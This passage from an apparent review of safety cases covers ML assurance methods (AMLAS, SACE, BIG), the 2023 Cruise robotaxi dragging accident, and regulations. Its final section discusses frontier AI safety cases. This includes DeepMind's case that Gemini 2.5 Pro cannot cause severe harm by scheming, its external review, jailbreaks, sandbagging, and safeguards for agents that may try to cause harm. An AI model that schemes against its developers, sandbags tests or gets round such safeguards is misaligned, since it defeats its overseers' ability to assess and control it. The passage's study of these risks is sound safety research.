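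The simulator provides the position of every cone, so the software can count the misses. A car on a real road does not have these positions, and would need another sensor or people to label the recordings. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although they will often show the same cones. Herd and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

Precise numbers can also make people seem to know more than they do. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, proposed Certus, a language in which engineers express belief in words, such as "very high", and can make that belief depend on the value of an indicator. Diemert evaluated it with several analyses and a case study. Words make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but two engineers may still mean different things by "very high".

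### What researchers have built

Denney and Pai have a preliminary version of their framework in AdvoCATE, NASA's safety-case tool. It imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators, and shows in green or red whether each one is within its threshold. So far it passes only the averages, not their uncertainty, through the risk model, so for the shuttle it would report 0.0023 accidents a year but not the 39% chance that the true rate still meets the target.

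Other tools differ mainly in how much they automate. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) presented ENTRUST, a method for systems that change their own configuration while running. Engineers write the argument with gaps, and after each change the software verifies the new configuration and fills the gaps with the results. Auditors can read every past version, and major changes can require a person's approval. *ACCESS* (2024) automates less. Its software checks selected parts of the safety case at runtime and reports whether they are still valid, but never takes control of the system.

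Rechecking everything after each change takes time. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) thought ENTRUST too slow for systems that may need a new configuration quickly, such as fleets of cooperating robots. They divided the safety argument into modules that match the system's services. A robot that maps obstacles may combine a distance sensor, a detection service and a map generator, each with its own module. When the robot swaps one service for another, software swaps the matching modules and assembles a new safety case before the new configuration runs.

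The modular approach of Mirzaei and colleagues could answer the objection that STPA diagrams show only one arrangement of a fleet. But it assumes that the argument for each basic service stays valid wherever the service is used. A distance sensor that is accurate enough for a slow robot may be too slow for a fast one, so the assembled argument has to show that the modules suit each other. Mirzaei and colleagues illustrated the approach with two robots in a factory, which shows how to write the modules but not whether the method works for a large fleet.

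Collaborative robots, or *cobots*, work beside people without a cage, so a dynamic safety case could be especially useful for them. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) examined how existing cobot standards can shape such a safety case, and looked for indicators that engineers can draw from it. They proposed basic argument patterns and explored techniques suited to cobot features such as limits on force and speed. They also suggested a *digital twin*, a simulation that runs alongside the real robot, to cover situations the robot has not yet met. They found that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", ten years after the original proposal.

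These demonstrations show that software can use data to update an argument, but not that operators who use such software have fewer accidents, or even that they notice problems sooner than operators with a good incident-reporting system. A useful trial would track the same indicators in two similar fleets, connect the indicators to the safety case in only one fleet, and measure how long each operator takes to act on a planted fault. Some operators will be legally required to monitor their systems regardless of the result.

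### Was the argument ever valid?

In 2023, Denney and colleagues raised an objection to their own idea: if a team has to change its argument because of operating data, the argument may have been invalid when the regulator approved it.

Whether the shuttle's safety claim was ever true depends on why the brakes fail. If the pads have worn faster than expected, the claim may have been true on the first day and become false later. If the brakes have always failed three times in 100, passengers have been riding with an inadequate backup from the start. The team cannot tell which happened from the total of six failures, but it might be able to from the age of each brake when it failed. The team has to update the safety case either way. If the brakes always failed this often, it should also find out why the original tests missed it and which other figures came from the same tests.

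The objection is more serious when a company relies on updates from the beginning. It could put a system into service with a weak argument and promise that operating data will fill the gaps, exposing passengers to risks that testing should have removed. Denney and colleagues avoid this by using operating data to confirm a level of safety that the team has already justified. A regulator could enforce the same principle by rejecting a plan to monitor a claim as evidence for the claim.

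### Too few accidents to count

Serious accidents are rare, so counting them takes a long time to produce useful evidence. To be 95% confident that a self-taxiing aircraft leaves the runway less than once in a million operations, an airport would need about 3 million operations without an excursion. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that calculated confidence may not reflect reality when there is too little operating evidence.

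Measuring barriers partly solves this problem, since 200 brake tests take much less time to collect than 200 overshoots. But it assumes that the tests resemble real demands. Suppose the normal brake fails mostly on ice, while depot staff test the backup brake indoors. If every overshoot happens on ice and the backup fails a quarter of the time there, the accident rate is 0.025 a year, more than ten times the estimate from the tests. More indoor tests would make the team more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

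Denney and Pai accept that people may reasonably doubt calculated probabilities for rare events. They suggest the risk ratio partly avoids this problem because it shows only whether the risk has gone up or down. This helps if the same error affects the old and new estimates equally. But the ratio is also 1 when the risk was too high at the start and has not changed.

The monitoring software may be unable to tell which conditions apply. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that a system cannot always determine whether it is raining, and that most monitors report only whether something has broken a limit. If a fleet records icy stops as dry, its brakes could look worse on dry track and better on ice than they are.

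### Hazards without an indicator

Engineers attach indicators to claims, and they write claims about hazards they know. If nobody has thought of a hazard, the dashboard can be entirely green on the day it hurts someone. Ratiu and colleagues listed 11 ways in which a set of SPIs might fail, and proposed eight *meta-SPIs* to detect such failures. These include counts of:

- losses that occurred although no lower-level indicator had given a warning;
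- violations for which engineers could find no cause;
- violations of an indicator that arrive before anyone has finished analysing the previous ones;
- violations that recur after the team thought it had fixed the problem.

The count of unexplained violations is probably the most useful for finding new hazards, because it can rise before anybody gets hurt. The count of losses without a warning rises only after harm has occurred. Managers can use the count of unfinished analyses to see that their engineers can't keep up, but not to find hazards. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated any of the eight measures.

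Habli argued that accidents are rarely total surprises, and that the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. The Nimrod accident partly supports this. A safety performance indicator (SPI) on the safety case's figure for fuel coupling leaks would have breached its threshold almost immediately. But the safety case did not mention the overflow valve, the more likely source of the fuel, so it contained no claim about the valve for an SPI to monitor.

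## Machine learning in vehicles, health care, defence and nuclear plant, 2019 to 2026

When conventional door software unlocks a door at the wrong moment, an engineer can usually find the lines of code responsible, change them and work out what else uses them. When a machine-learned component such as a neural network overlooks a person in a dark coat, an engineer can't trace the error to a particular line or number. The network consists of millions of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the network's answers fit a set of examples.

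The examples therefore largely replace a written specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe data as "encoding the requirements" that the finished model will embody. This saves developers from writing a rule for every kind of coat, but it works badly for accidents, which are rare and so barely appear in ordinary data.

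### From a hazard to a model version

Suppose that the train operator stops using guards to check the doors before departure. It installs cameras and a neural network that reports anybody caught in a door. The hazard log now needs a longer chain of records beneath the hazard. (The details are invented.)

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-061 | The train starts moving with a person caught in a door |
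| System safety requirement SR-40 | The train must not start while a person or their clothing is caught |
| Model safety requirement MR-12 | The network must detect at least 99% of caught people in each of 20 combinations of light, weather and clothing |
| Data requirement DR-31 | The verification set must have 500 images of caught people for each combination, and the training set 2,000 |
| Dataset version DS-7 | The training images, their labels and the instructions given to the labellers |
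| Training run RUN-58 | DS-7, the training code, its settings and the random seed |
| Model version M-3.4 | The network that RUN-58 produced |
| Test VT-19 | The results of M-3.4 on verification set VS-4, listed by combination |

An engineer can follow the chain in either direction. If an auditor finds that labellers marked trapped scarves in DS-7 as "clear", the links lead to every model trained on DS-7, and then to the tests and claims that depend on those models. The auditor should also check VS-4, because if the same people labelled it, VT-19 may have counted wrong answers as right.

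If a train drags somebody by a scarf, the engineer starts from the model version in that train and works back. If DR-31 did not mention scarves, the requirement was incomplete. If it did but DS-7 contained only a handful of them, the team collected the wrong data. If DS-7 contained thousands, the problem is probably in the training or the cameras. Each fault needs a different repair, and a team that had kept only the model file could not tell which fault it had.

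Retraining is the hardest change to track because it adjusts all the numbers in the network at once and may change any of the network's answers. When a programmer edits one module of conventional software, by contrast, the program's structure gives some idea of where the effects will stop.

The overall score can hide this. Suppose M-3.4 misses 50 of the 10,000 people in the verification set, with no more than four misses in any combination. The retrained M-3.5 misses only 40, but 21 of them are among the 500 images of dark coats in rain at night. A safety case that cited only the overall detection rate would show an improvement from 99.5% to 99.6%, even though the rate for that combination has fallen to 95.8%, below the required 99%.

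The link from VT-19 to its claim should therefore record that the test supports the claim only for M-3.4. Once the operator installs M-3.5, a query for hazards without current evidence will return every hazard that relied on a test of the old network. Repeating those tests is a lot of work. A computer can repeat an image test overnight, but trials with people on a real platform take much longer. A team can reduce this work by giving part of the job to a simpler device, such as a pressure-sensitive door edge, so that less of the argument depends on the network. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this when engineers allocate safety requirements.

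The team should also record how often it has used each verification set. A model with a true miss rate of 1.5% for people in one combination has about a 24% chance of missing five or fewer out of 500 and passing by luck. If the team submitted ten such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 94%. The results would not be fully independent, because every model is tested on the same images, but a pass on the tenth attempt still deserves more suspicion than a pass on the first.

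### The records AMLAS produces

AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in February 2021, sets out a six-stage process for building this chain. Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation.

| Stage | Main records it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the learned component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements on the model, and the results of validating them |
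| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification datasets; a data generation log; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results, and a log of how the team obtained them |
| 6. Model deployment | A log of erroneous behaviour, and integration test results |

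*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, lists 34 records, lettered A to HH. Outputs of the six stages make up 23 of them, and the rest are inputs such as the description of the operating environment and the templates for the arguments.

Stage 2 turns a requirement about the world into one that a developer can test. In the guidance's driving example, the system has to identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a limit on the rectangle it draws around each pedestrian, which may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that contains them. Somebody has to justify that translation, and the record of the justification matters later because 10% may no longer be good enough if, for example, the car gets a faster engine.

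In stage 3 the team writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. Hawkins and colleagues show how quickly completeness increases the amount of data needed, using a system that recognises 43 road signs. Combining the signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations, so the team would need almost 1.7 million images at 100 per combination. They accept that the data for most practical systems cannot be complete, and ask the team to record which areas are missing and why this is tolerable.

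Labels need version numbers as much as images do. The guidance cites a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers changed how three specialists settled on the correct labels. A hospital that saw only the scores might think the model had improved. An overall score can also hide an imbalance in the training data. The guidance gives the example of a model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

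AMLAS keeps the verification data away from the developers, because people who have seen the test images can fix the model's failures on those images without fixing the general weakness. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, which gives some protection against confirmation bias.

The method mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before the product enters service, so it is less suited to a system that keeps learning on the road. It also depends on somebody else having allocated the right safety requirements to the component. A team could complete all 34 records for the door camera and still miss a hazard that arises from how the camera, the driver and the brakes interact.

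### SACE and the whole system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the companion method, which covers that larger system in eight stages.

| Stage | Main records it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The system's autonomous capabilities, a model of the domain it will operate in, and its operating scenarios |
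| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the system's decisions, and a validated list of hazardous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | A specification of how the system must behave to control those scenarios |
| 4. Safety requirements | Validated requirements for each level of the design |
| 5. Design assurance | The design at each level, with reviews and justifications |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Failures that the design itself could introduce, and measures against them |
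| 7. Operation out of context | Evidence that the system recognises the edge of its domain, and a strategy for minimising risk beyond it |
| 8. Verification | A verification strategy and the results |

Stage 2 records a hazard as an operating scenario, a relevant state of the environment and a decision by the system. For the train, a hazard might be "the train is ready to leave, a passenger's scarf is caught, and the system decides that the doors are clear". This format keeps context that older failure logs often leave out.

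The domain model needs the right amount of detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Lidar may not detect translucent walls or doors, and a domain model that lists only "walls" and "doors" doesn't distinguish these from opaque ones. If the company later moves to an office with glass doors, an engineer can spot the problem only if the model includes what the doors are made of.

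York first issued SACE in July 2022 and revised it in July 2026, when it renamed some of the records in stage 8. A project that cites a SACE record should therefore also cite the version of the guidance. The method covers one autonomous system at a time and stops when that system enters service. Monitoring, maintenance and later changes belong to a separate process, so a company that follows SACE still needs another way to keep its safety case up to date.

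### The BIG argument, and a drug dose

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, join these methods into one structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. At the top is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and how far it restricts people's choices. Below it come arguments about the whole system, based on SACE, and about each model, based on AMLAS. (A further branch covers general-purpose models.)

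Their clearest example of a link from a hazard to a training run comes from a model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm a patient, so the researchers counted how often each policy changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

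| Policy | Large dose changes, out of 2,160 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

To get the modified model, they gave the network information about the relative change in dose and added a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

> added penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to the limit and grows with the excess beyond it. The weight λ controls how strongly training discourages large changes. A reviewer can trace the hazard "sudden change in vasopressor dose" to a number in the training code, and from there to the test that counted 170 cases.

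The result is good evidence that a team can address a hazard during training, but it does not show that patients did better, because the researchers compared recommendations for past cases. The modified model still made large changes almost three times as often as the clinicians. Some of the clinicians' large changes may have been right, so a model that never made one could also be dangerous. Because the team retrained the whole policy, it would have to repeat its tests for every other hazard, such as giving too much fluid.

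The ethical layer can add links an engineer would not think of. If a passenger asks the railway to delete images of them, respect for privacy may require a new version of DS-7, after which nobody can reproduce RUN-58 exactly. Somebody then has to decide how much of the audit trail to give up, and BIG provides a place to record that decision but no rule for making it.

Habli and colleagues say the field urgently needs case studies on actual AI systems. Their examples illustrate individual parts of the structure, and most come from their own earlier research. It is still an open question whether a company could maintain all the layers through a year of monthly retraining.

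### Where the uncertainty comes from

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) start from the underlying causes of uncertainty in a safety argument and ask what conventional methods lack. They identify several extensions which, combined in a single framework, "may go some way" to closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

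AMLAS already names one cause, the *semantic gap*, which is the difference between what people want a component to do and what they manage to write down. Everyone agrees that the train must not leave with a person caught in a door, but it is much less clear whether the label "caught" should apply to a balloon string or a coat that would pull free. Two labellers may disagree, and the network will learn some mixture of their answers.

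Later steps in the chain add more uncertainty. The images may come from stations that differ from those on a new route. A detection rate measured on single images may also poorly predict performance when a camera captures the same passenger in 50 frames, because the network may make the same mistake in every frame. More testing on the same kind of image would narrow the error bars on the detection rate without resolving these doubts. Each doubt needs its own record, with an owner and a rule for closing it, like the question about radar on wet leaves.

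### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) published two reports on the accident in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. One, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers the company's dealings with regulators. The other is a partly redacted engineering review by the consultancy Exponent.

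*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in these reports. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
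| −0.25 seconds | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds | It comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 seconds | It detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| 8.8 seconds | It comes to rest |

The car's response to a collision depended on where it had been hit. The software determined this from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

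The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere further to pull over. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a proper stopping place. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Like the Nimrod's overflow valve and hot duct, the car's parts seem to have worked as designed.

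The next table shows how a hazard log and safety case might have recorded this. The findings are Exponent's, but the entries are a reconstruction because Exponent's brief excluded Cruise's wider safety systems. The row about tests is the most speculative.

| Reconstructed record | What the accident revealed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the car drives on with a person trapped beneath it | This happened | Reopen the entry, or add it if the log has none |
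| Control: after a less severe collision, the car pulls over out of traffic | The control did the dragging | List the same manoeuvre as a cause of the hazard |
| Assumption: tracking data show which part of the car was hit | The sensors lost sight of a person close to the bumper | Mark the assumption as false, and check everything that relies on it |
| Assumption: the map labels lane edges correctly | One label was wrong | Require a safe response even when the map is wrong |
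| Evidence: tests of the response to a collision | Any test with the person in full view does not apply | Repeat the tests with people partly hidden or under the car |

The row for the control is the most instructive. A stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, and pulling over reduces it. An analyst who recorded the manoeuvre only as a control might never have asked when it would do harm. An analyst using STPA would have asked how the car's process model could be wrong, which leads fairly directly to the possibility that the car wrongly detects a side impact.

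Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 950 driverless systems with the collision detection software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. Cruise identified them from its software release records, which is a benefit of keeping versions. *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software* (James, 2023) reported two days later that the company had already issued the software update.

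The recall dealt with what the car did after a collision. NHTSA had also opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, following two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Caution around pedestrians belongs to a different branch of the safety case, where machine learning plays a larger part.

Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go. The model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. Later, the model's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might hit each other. Exponent lists as a contributing factor the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane. In the records, this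 would reopen the requirements for the prediction model and the scenarios in its verification data. Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical", but AMLAS expects a verification team to look for roughly this kind of case.

Exponent concludes that the car's first impact with the pedestrian may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Koopman disagrees, arguing from Exponent's own stopping-distance analysis that the car could have avoided her by braking the moment she entered its lane.

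A rough calculation supports Koopman, though narrowly. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres per second, and she was 6.6 metres ahead. On a dry road, hard braking at 0.9 g (nine-tenths of the acceleration of gravity) would stop it in about 3.8 metres. That leaves 2.8 metres, or about a third of a second at that speed, for the computer to recognise the danger and apply full braking. The calculation assumes that she stayed where she landed. A fast computer could plausibly have reacted that quickly, but most human drivers could not. A safety case that claims quicker reactions than a human's should specify which of these two standards the system is meant to meet.

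The dragging is easier to judge. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known of the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a shorter account, argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. Operators connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

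San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars that got in the way of emergency crews, and a car that stops and waits after every bump will do so more often. Under Kelly and McDermid's procedure, the repair counts as a change in its own right, so the entry for blocked emergency vehicles would also need to be reopened. Pedestrians' lives should take priority here, but someone should record the trade-off and count how often the cars now block the road.

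### What the rules require after approval

Regulators have taken different routes to keeping such records current.

United Nations Regulations 156, on vehicle software updates, and 157, on automated lane keeping, have applied since 2021. European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires a safety management system and reporting from vehicles in service. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft global regulation on automated driving that would also require a safety case from manufacturers.

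In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to suppliers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both are older than the current wave of AI products and have no special provisions for retraining. In December 2022, the United States Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a medical device before making them. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI products two years later.

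British defence projects follow JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, alongside the existing safety rules. In British nuclear plants, a learned component comes under the same site licence conditions as any other equipment, including condition 22, which covers modifications.

| Rules | Required records | Who updates them | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and EU vehicle rules | Software versions and updates; safety management processes; critical incidents | Vehicle manufacturer | An update that affects an approved system, a critical incident, or a newly found safety gap |
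| DCB0129 | Hazard log and clinical safety case for the product | Supplier, with a clinician as safety officer | A new release, an incident or a new hazard |
| DCB0160 | Hazard log and clinical safety case for local use | Hospital or other care provider, with its own safety officer | A change to the product or its use, or an incident |
| FDA change plans | Planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effects | Device manufacturer | A change that falls outside the plan |
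| JSP 936 | Safety and ethical risks over the system's life | Defence project team, under a senior officer responsible for AI | A significant change to the system or its use |
| British nuclear licence | Safety case and records of modifications | Site operator | A modification, or a periodic review |

The two English standards sensibly divide the work between supplier and hospital. A supplier that retrains the sepsis model knows which data it used and can repeat the dose tests, but only the hospital knows that its night staff have begun to accept the model's advice without checking it. Each needs a hazard log, and the hospital can't review its log for a new model version until the supplier tells it about the change. If the supplier updates the model remotely and describes the release as "performance improvements", the hospital's safety case can go out of date without anybody there noticing.

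The American plans suit machine learning better in one respect, because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the tests before anyone has seen the results, which makes it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards. A badly written plan could still allow the kind of drift that Denney and Pai try to expose. If each of five updates detected 1% fewer cases than the version before it, the fifth would detect about 5% fewer than the original. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the regulator first approved, and limit the decline in detection for each important group of patients.

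Vehicle rules put more weight on the manufacturer's processes. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to work out whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. This is easy for a conventional change to the entertainment system. Retraining a perception model nearly always affects something they have approved, so the main question is how much the manufacturer has to test again.

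Nuclear regulators are still deciding how much guidance to add. The British, Canadian and American regulators published joint principles on AI in September 2024. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by ONR, the British regulator, considers how regulation could safely enable AI in nuclear operations and how to deal with AI's uncertainty. It advises ONR and does not bind operators. The regulators' caution does little harm where an operator uses AI to plan maintenance or sort inspection images and a qualified person checks the result. A learned component in a reactor's protection system would be a much harder case, because nobody could collect data from enough real emergencies to train or test it.

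All these rules depend on information reaching the people who keep the records, and the Cruise investigation describes in unusual detail how that can fail. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Employees acknowledged that they had not followed parts of the company's incident response protocol. The full video of the accident was available at 2:14 a.m., but nobody posted it to the main response channel until 6:28 a.m. A contractor at the scene took about 100 photographs, but there was no quick way to get what they showed to the company's leaders.

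Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the remote operators connected to the car before an internal review weeks later. One of them had been able to "see and hear bumps" as the car moved. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, but the people briefing the regulators relied on the video to show it. Connection problems probably kept several regulators from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the meeting.

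## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models, 2024 to 2026

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment. The network that monitors a train door has one use, but people ask the same large language model to draft letters, write software and plan chemistry experiments. Developers also discover much of what the model can do only after training it. Both facts make it hard to decide what a safety case should cover and how long it should stay valid.

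Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, took up safety cases in 2024. Two papers that year, one led by Joshua Clymer and the other by Marie Buhl, proposed them for frontier models and cited their use in other safety-critical industries. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government research body that became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, made safety cases part of its research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their *safety frameworks*, the policies in which companies set out their models' main risks and how they will measure and respond to them.

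### Sketches, templates and one real model

A safety case applies one set of commitments to one system, whereas a framework applies to a whole company. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe how AISI expects a company to use a safety case. The writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for faults in it. The red team either returns it with comments or passes it to the decision-maker for the model, who can also send it back.

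The safety case can remain useful after release. If somebody posts a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, on social media, the company's incident team can check whether the case already allows for it and decide whether the safeguards are still good enough.

Most of the published examples are sketches, which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, or templates, which are rough arguments with blanks to fill in. They argue for quite different claims:

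- A 2024 template from AISI argues that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, and relies on tests of those abilities.
- A 2025 sketch by Tomek Korbak and others argues that a company can safely use an AI agent for research even if the agent is trying to cause harm. It relies on tests of the safeguards around the agent.
- A 2025 example by Clymer and others argues that safeguards keep misuse of a model acceptably low. It combines descriptions of likely attackers, red-team results and the company's plans for responding to incidents.
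- Google DeepMind's 2025 case argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

The DeepMind case is the most useful for judging the method because it concerns a real product. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Researchers do not know, for example, how to word the top claim, how far test results generalise, or whether future models might deliberately do badly on tests (*sandbagging*).

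### The York criticism

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, researchers at York, argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work used the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main criticism is that the published cases justify a finished model at release. The developer tests the model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe. By contrast, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one step.

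Suppose tests show that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. A safety case written for release would describe the tests, the training that taught the model to refuse such requests, and a second round of tests. A through-life safety case would also record whether the developer had considered removing the relevant chemistry from the training data, why it decided against this, and what it would watch for after release. The team building the next model could then reconsider the decision before training starts.

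Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear below it, one involving a deceptive model and the other help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research rather than from one company's records, so the diagram shows how to organise an argument but does not show that any particular model is safe.

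They also think AI companies are well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish test results, blog posts about safety concerns and *system cards*, which describe a model's risks and safeguards at release. But system cards don't amount to a log, because if one card lists a concern and the next omits it, readers can't tell whether the company solved the problem or stopped looking.

The choice of hazards should be recorded too. Clymer's paper focuses on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal in a model becomes a hazard under this definition. If the log covers only catastrophes, an early, fairly harmless sign of the same fault may go unrecorded.

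Developers can reasonably argue that testing the finished model may provide the best evidence available, because retraining can unpredictably change any of its answers. The risks are also new, and a model can change several times while an aircraft manufacturer approves one modification. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may not transfer.

The criticism applies more to the published sketches than to what their writers intended. Buhl and colleagues also describe a safety case that develops alongside the model, and other researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier models. But the unpredictability of training is a poor reason to leave training decisions out of the record, because later engineers have more need to know about a change in the data when nobody can predict its effect.

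AI developers have since begun to pay more attention to the period before release. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. Two weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warned that risks were now emerging during development.

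### Greenblatt's doubts

In a January 2025 post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies are unlikely to produce *high-assurance* safety cases, which would justify great confidence in safety, if very powerful AI arrives soon. He thought that securing the models well enough and dealing with the risk of scheming would be too difficult.

According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt also thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they worsen people's judgement, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They see his objection as a version of the old complaint about paper safety, which the Nimrod review made forcefully.

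Their reply answers the objection about judgement better than the one about feasibility. A well-kept log can't make a model secure. If a company is going to release a model without strong evidence of safety, it would do better to publish a list of open hazards and doubts than an argument that the model is safe. Hazard analysis and tracking are useful for such a list even if Greenblatt is right that a full safety argument isn't feasible.

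### An outside review of DeepMind's case

The most detailed test of a published frontier case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), appeared in April 2026. It used Assurance 2.0, the method in which an unresolved defeater blocks the top claim. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

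The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out ways the system could cause harm and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. Many of the problems they later analysed in detail had been visible on the first reading. When they went back to their early list at the end, they found a few significant doubts that nobody had followed up.

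DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both great stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but much of the supporting material was missing.

| What a reviewer needs | What DeepMind published | Why the gap matters |
|---|---|---|
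| Purpose of the case | A research paper, which the model card also cites | The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the release decision |
| Model of the system | Descriptions of the models and tests | The claim might cover the model alone, or also its tools, memory and guardrails |
| Model of the environment | A statement that the case covers "internal deployment" | This could mean DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
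| Structured hazard log | Three threats described in prose: sabotage of code, research and decisions | The threats had no ratings for severity or likelihood, and no argument showed that the list was complete |
| Period of validity | Immediate successor models within four months | No measurable change in the model would end the period early |

Without a system model, nobody can tell whether a change, such as an engineer giving the AI model access to a new code repository, affects the safety case. The reviewers also pointed out that the case relied on the AI model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was working to improve. A model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers, so ordinary product development could make the safety case false.

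The four-month period also leaves little time for outside review. DeepMind published its case in May 2025, so the period would have ended around September, but the review did not appear until April 2026. Even if the reviewers had started on the day of publication, their three months of work would have taken most of the period.

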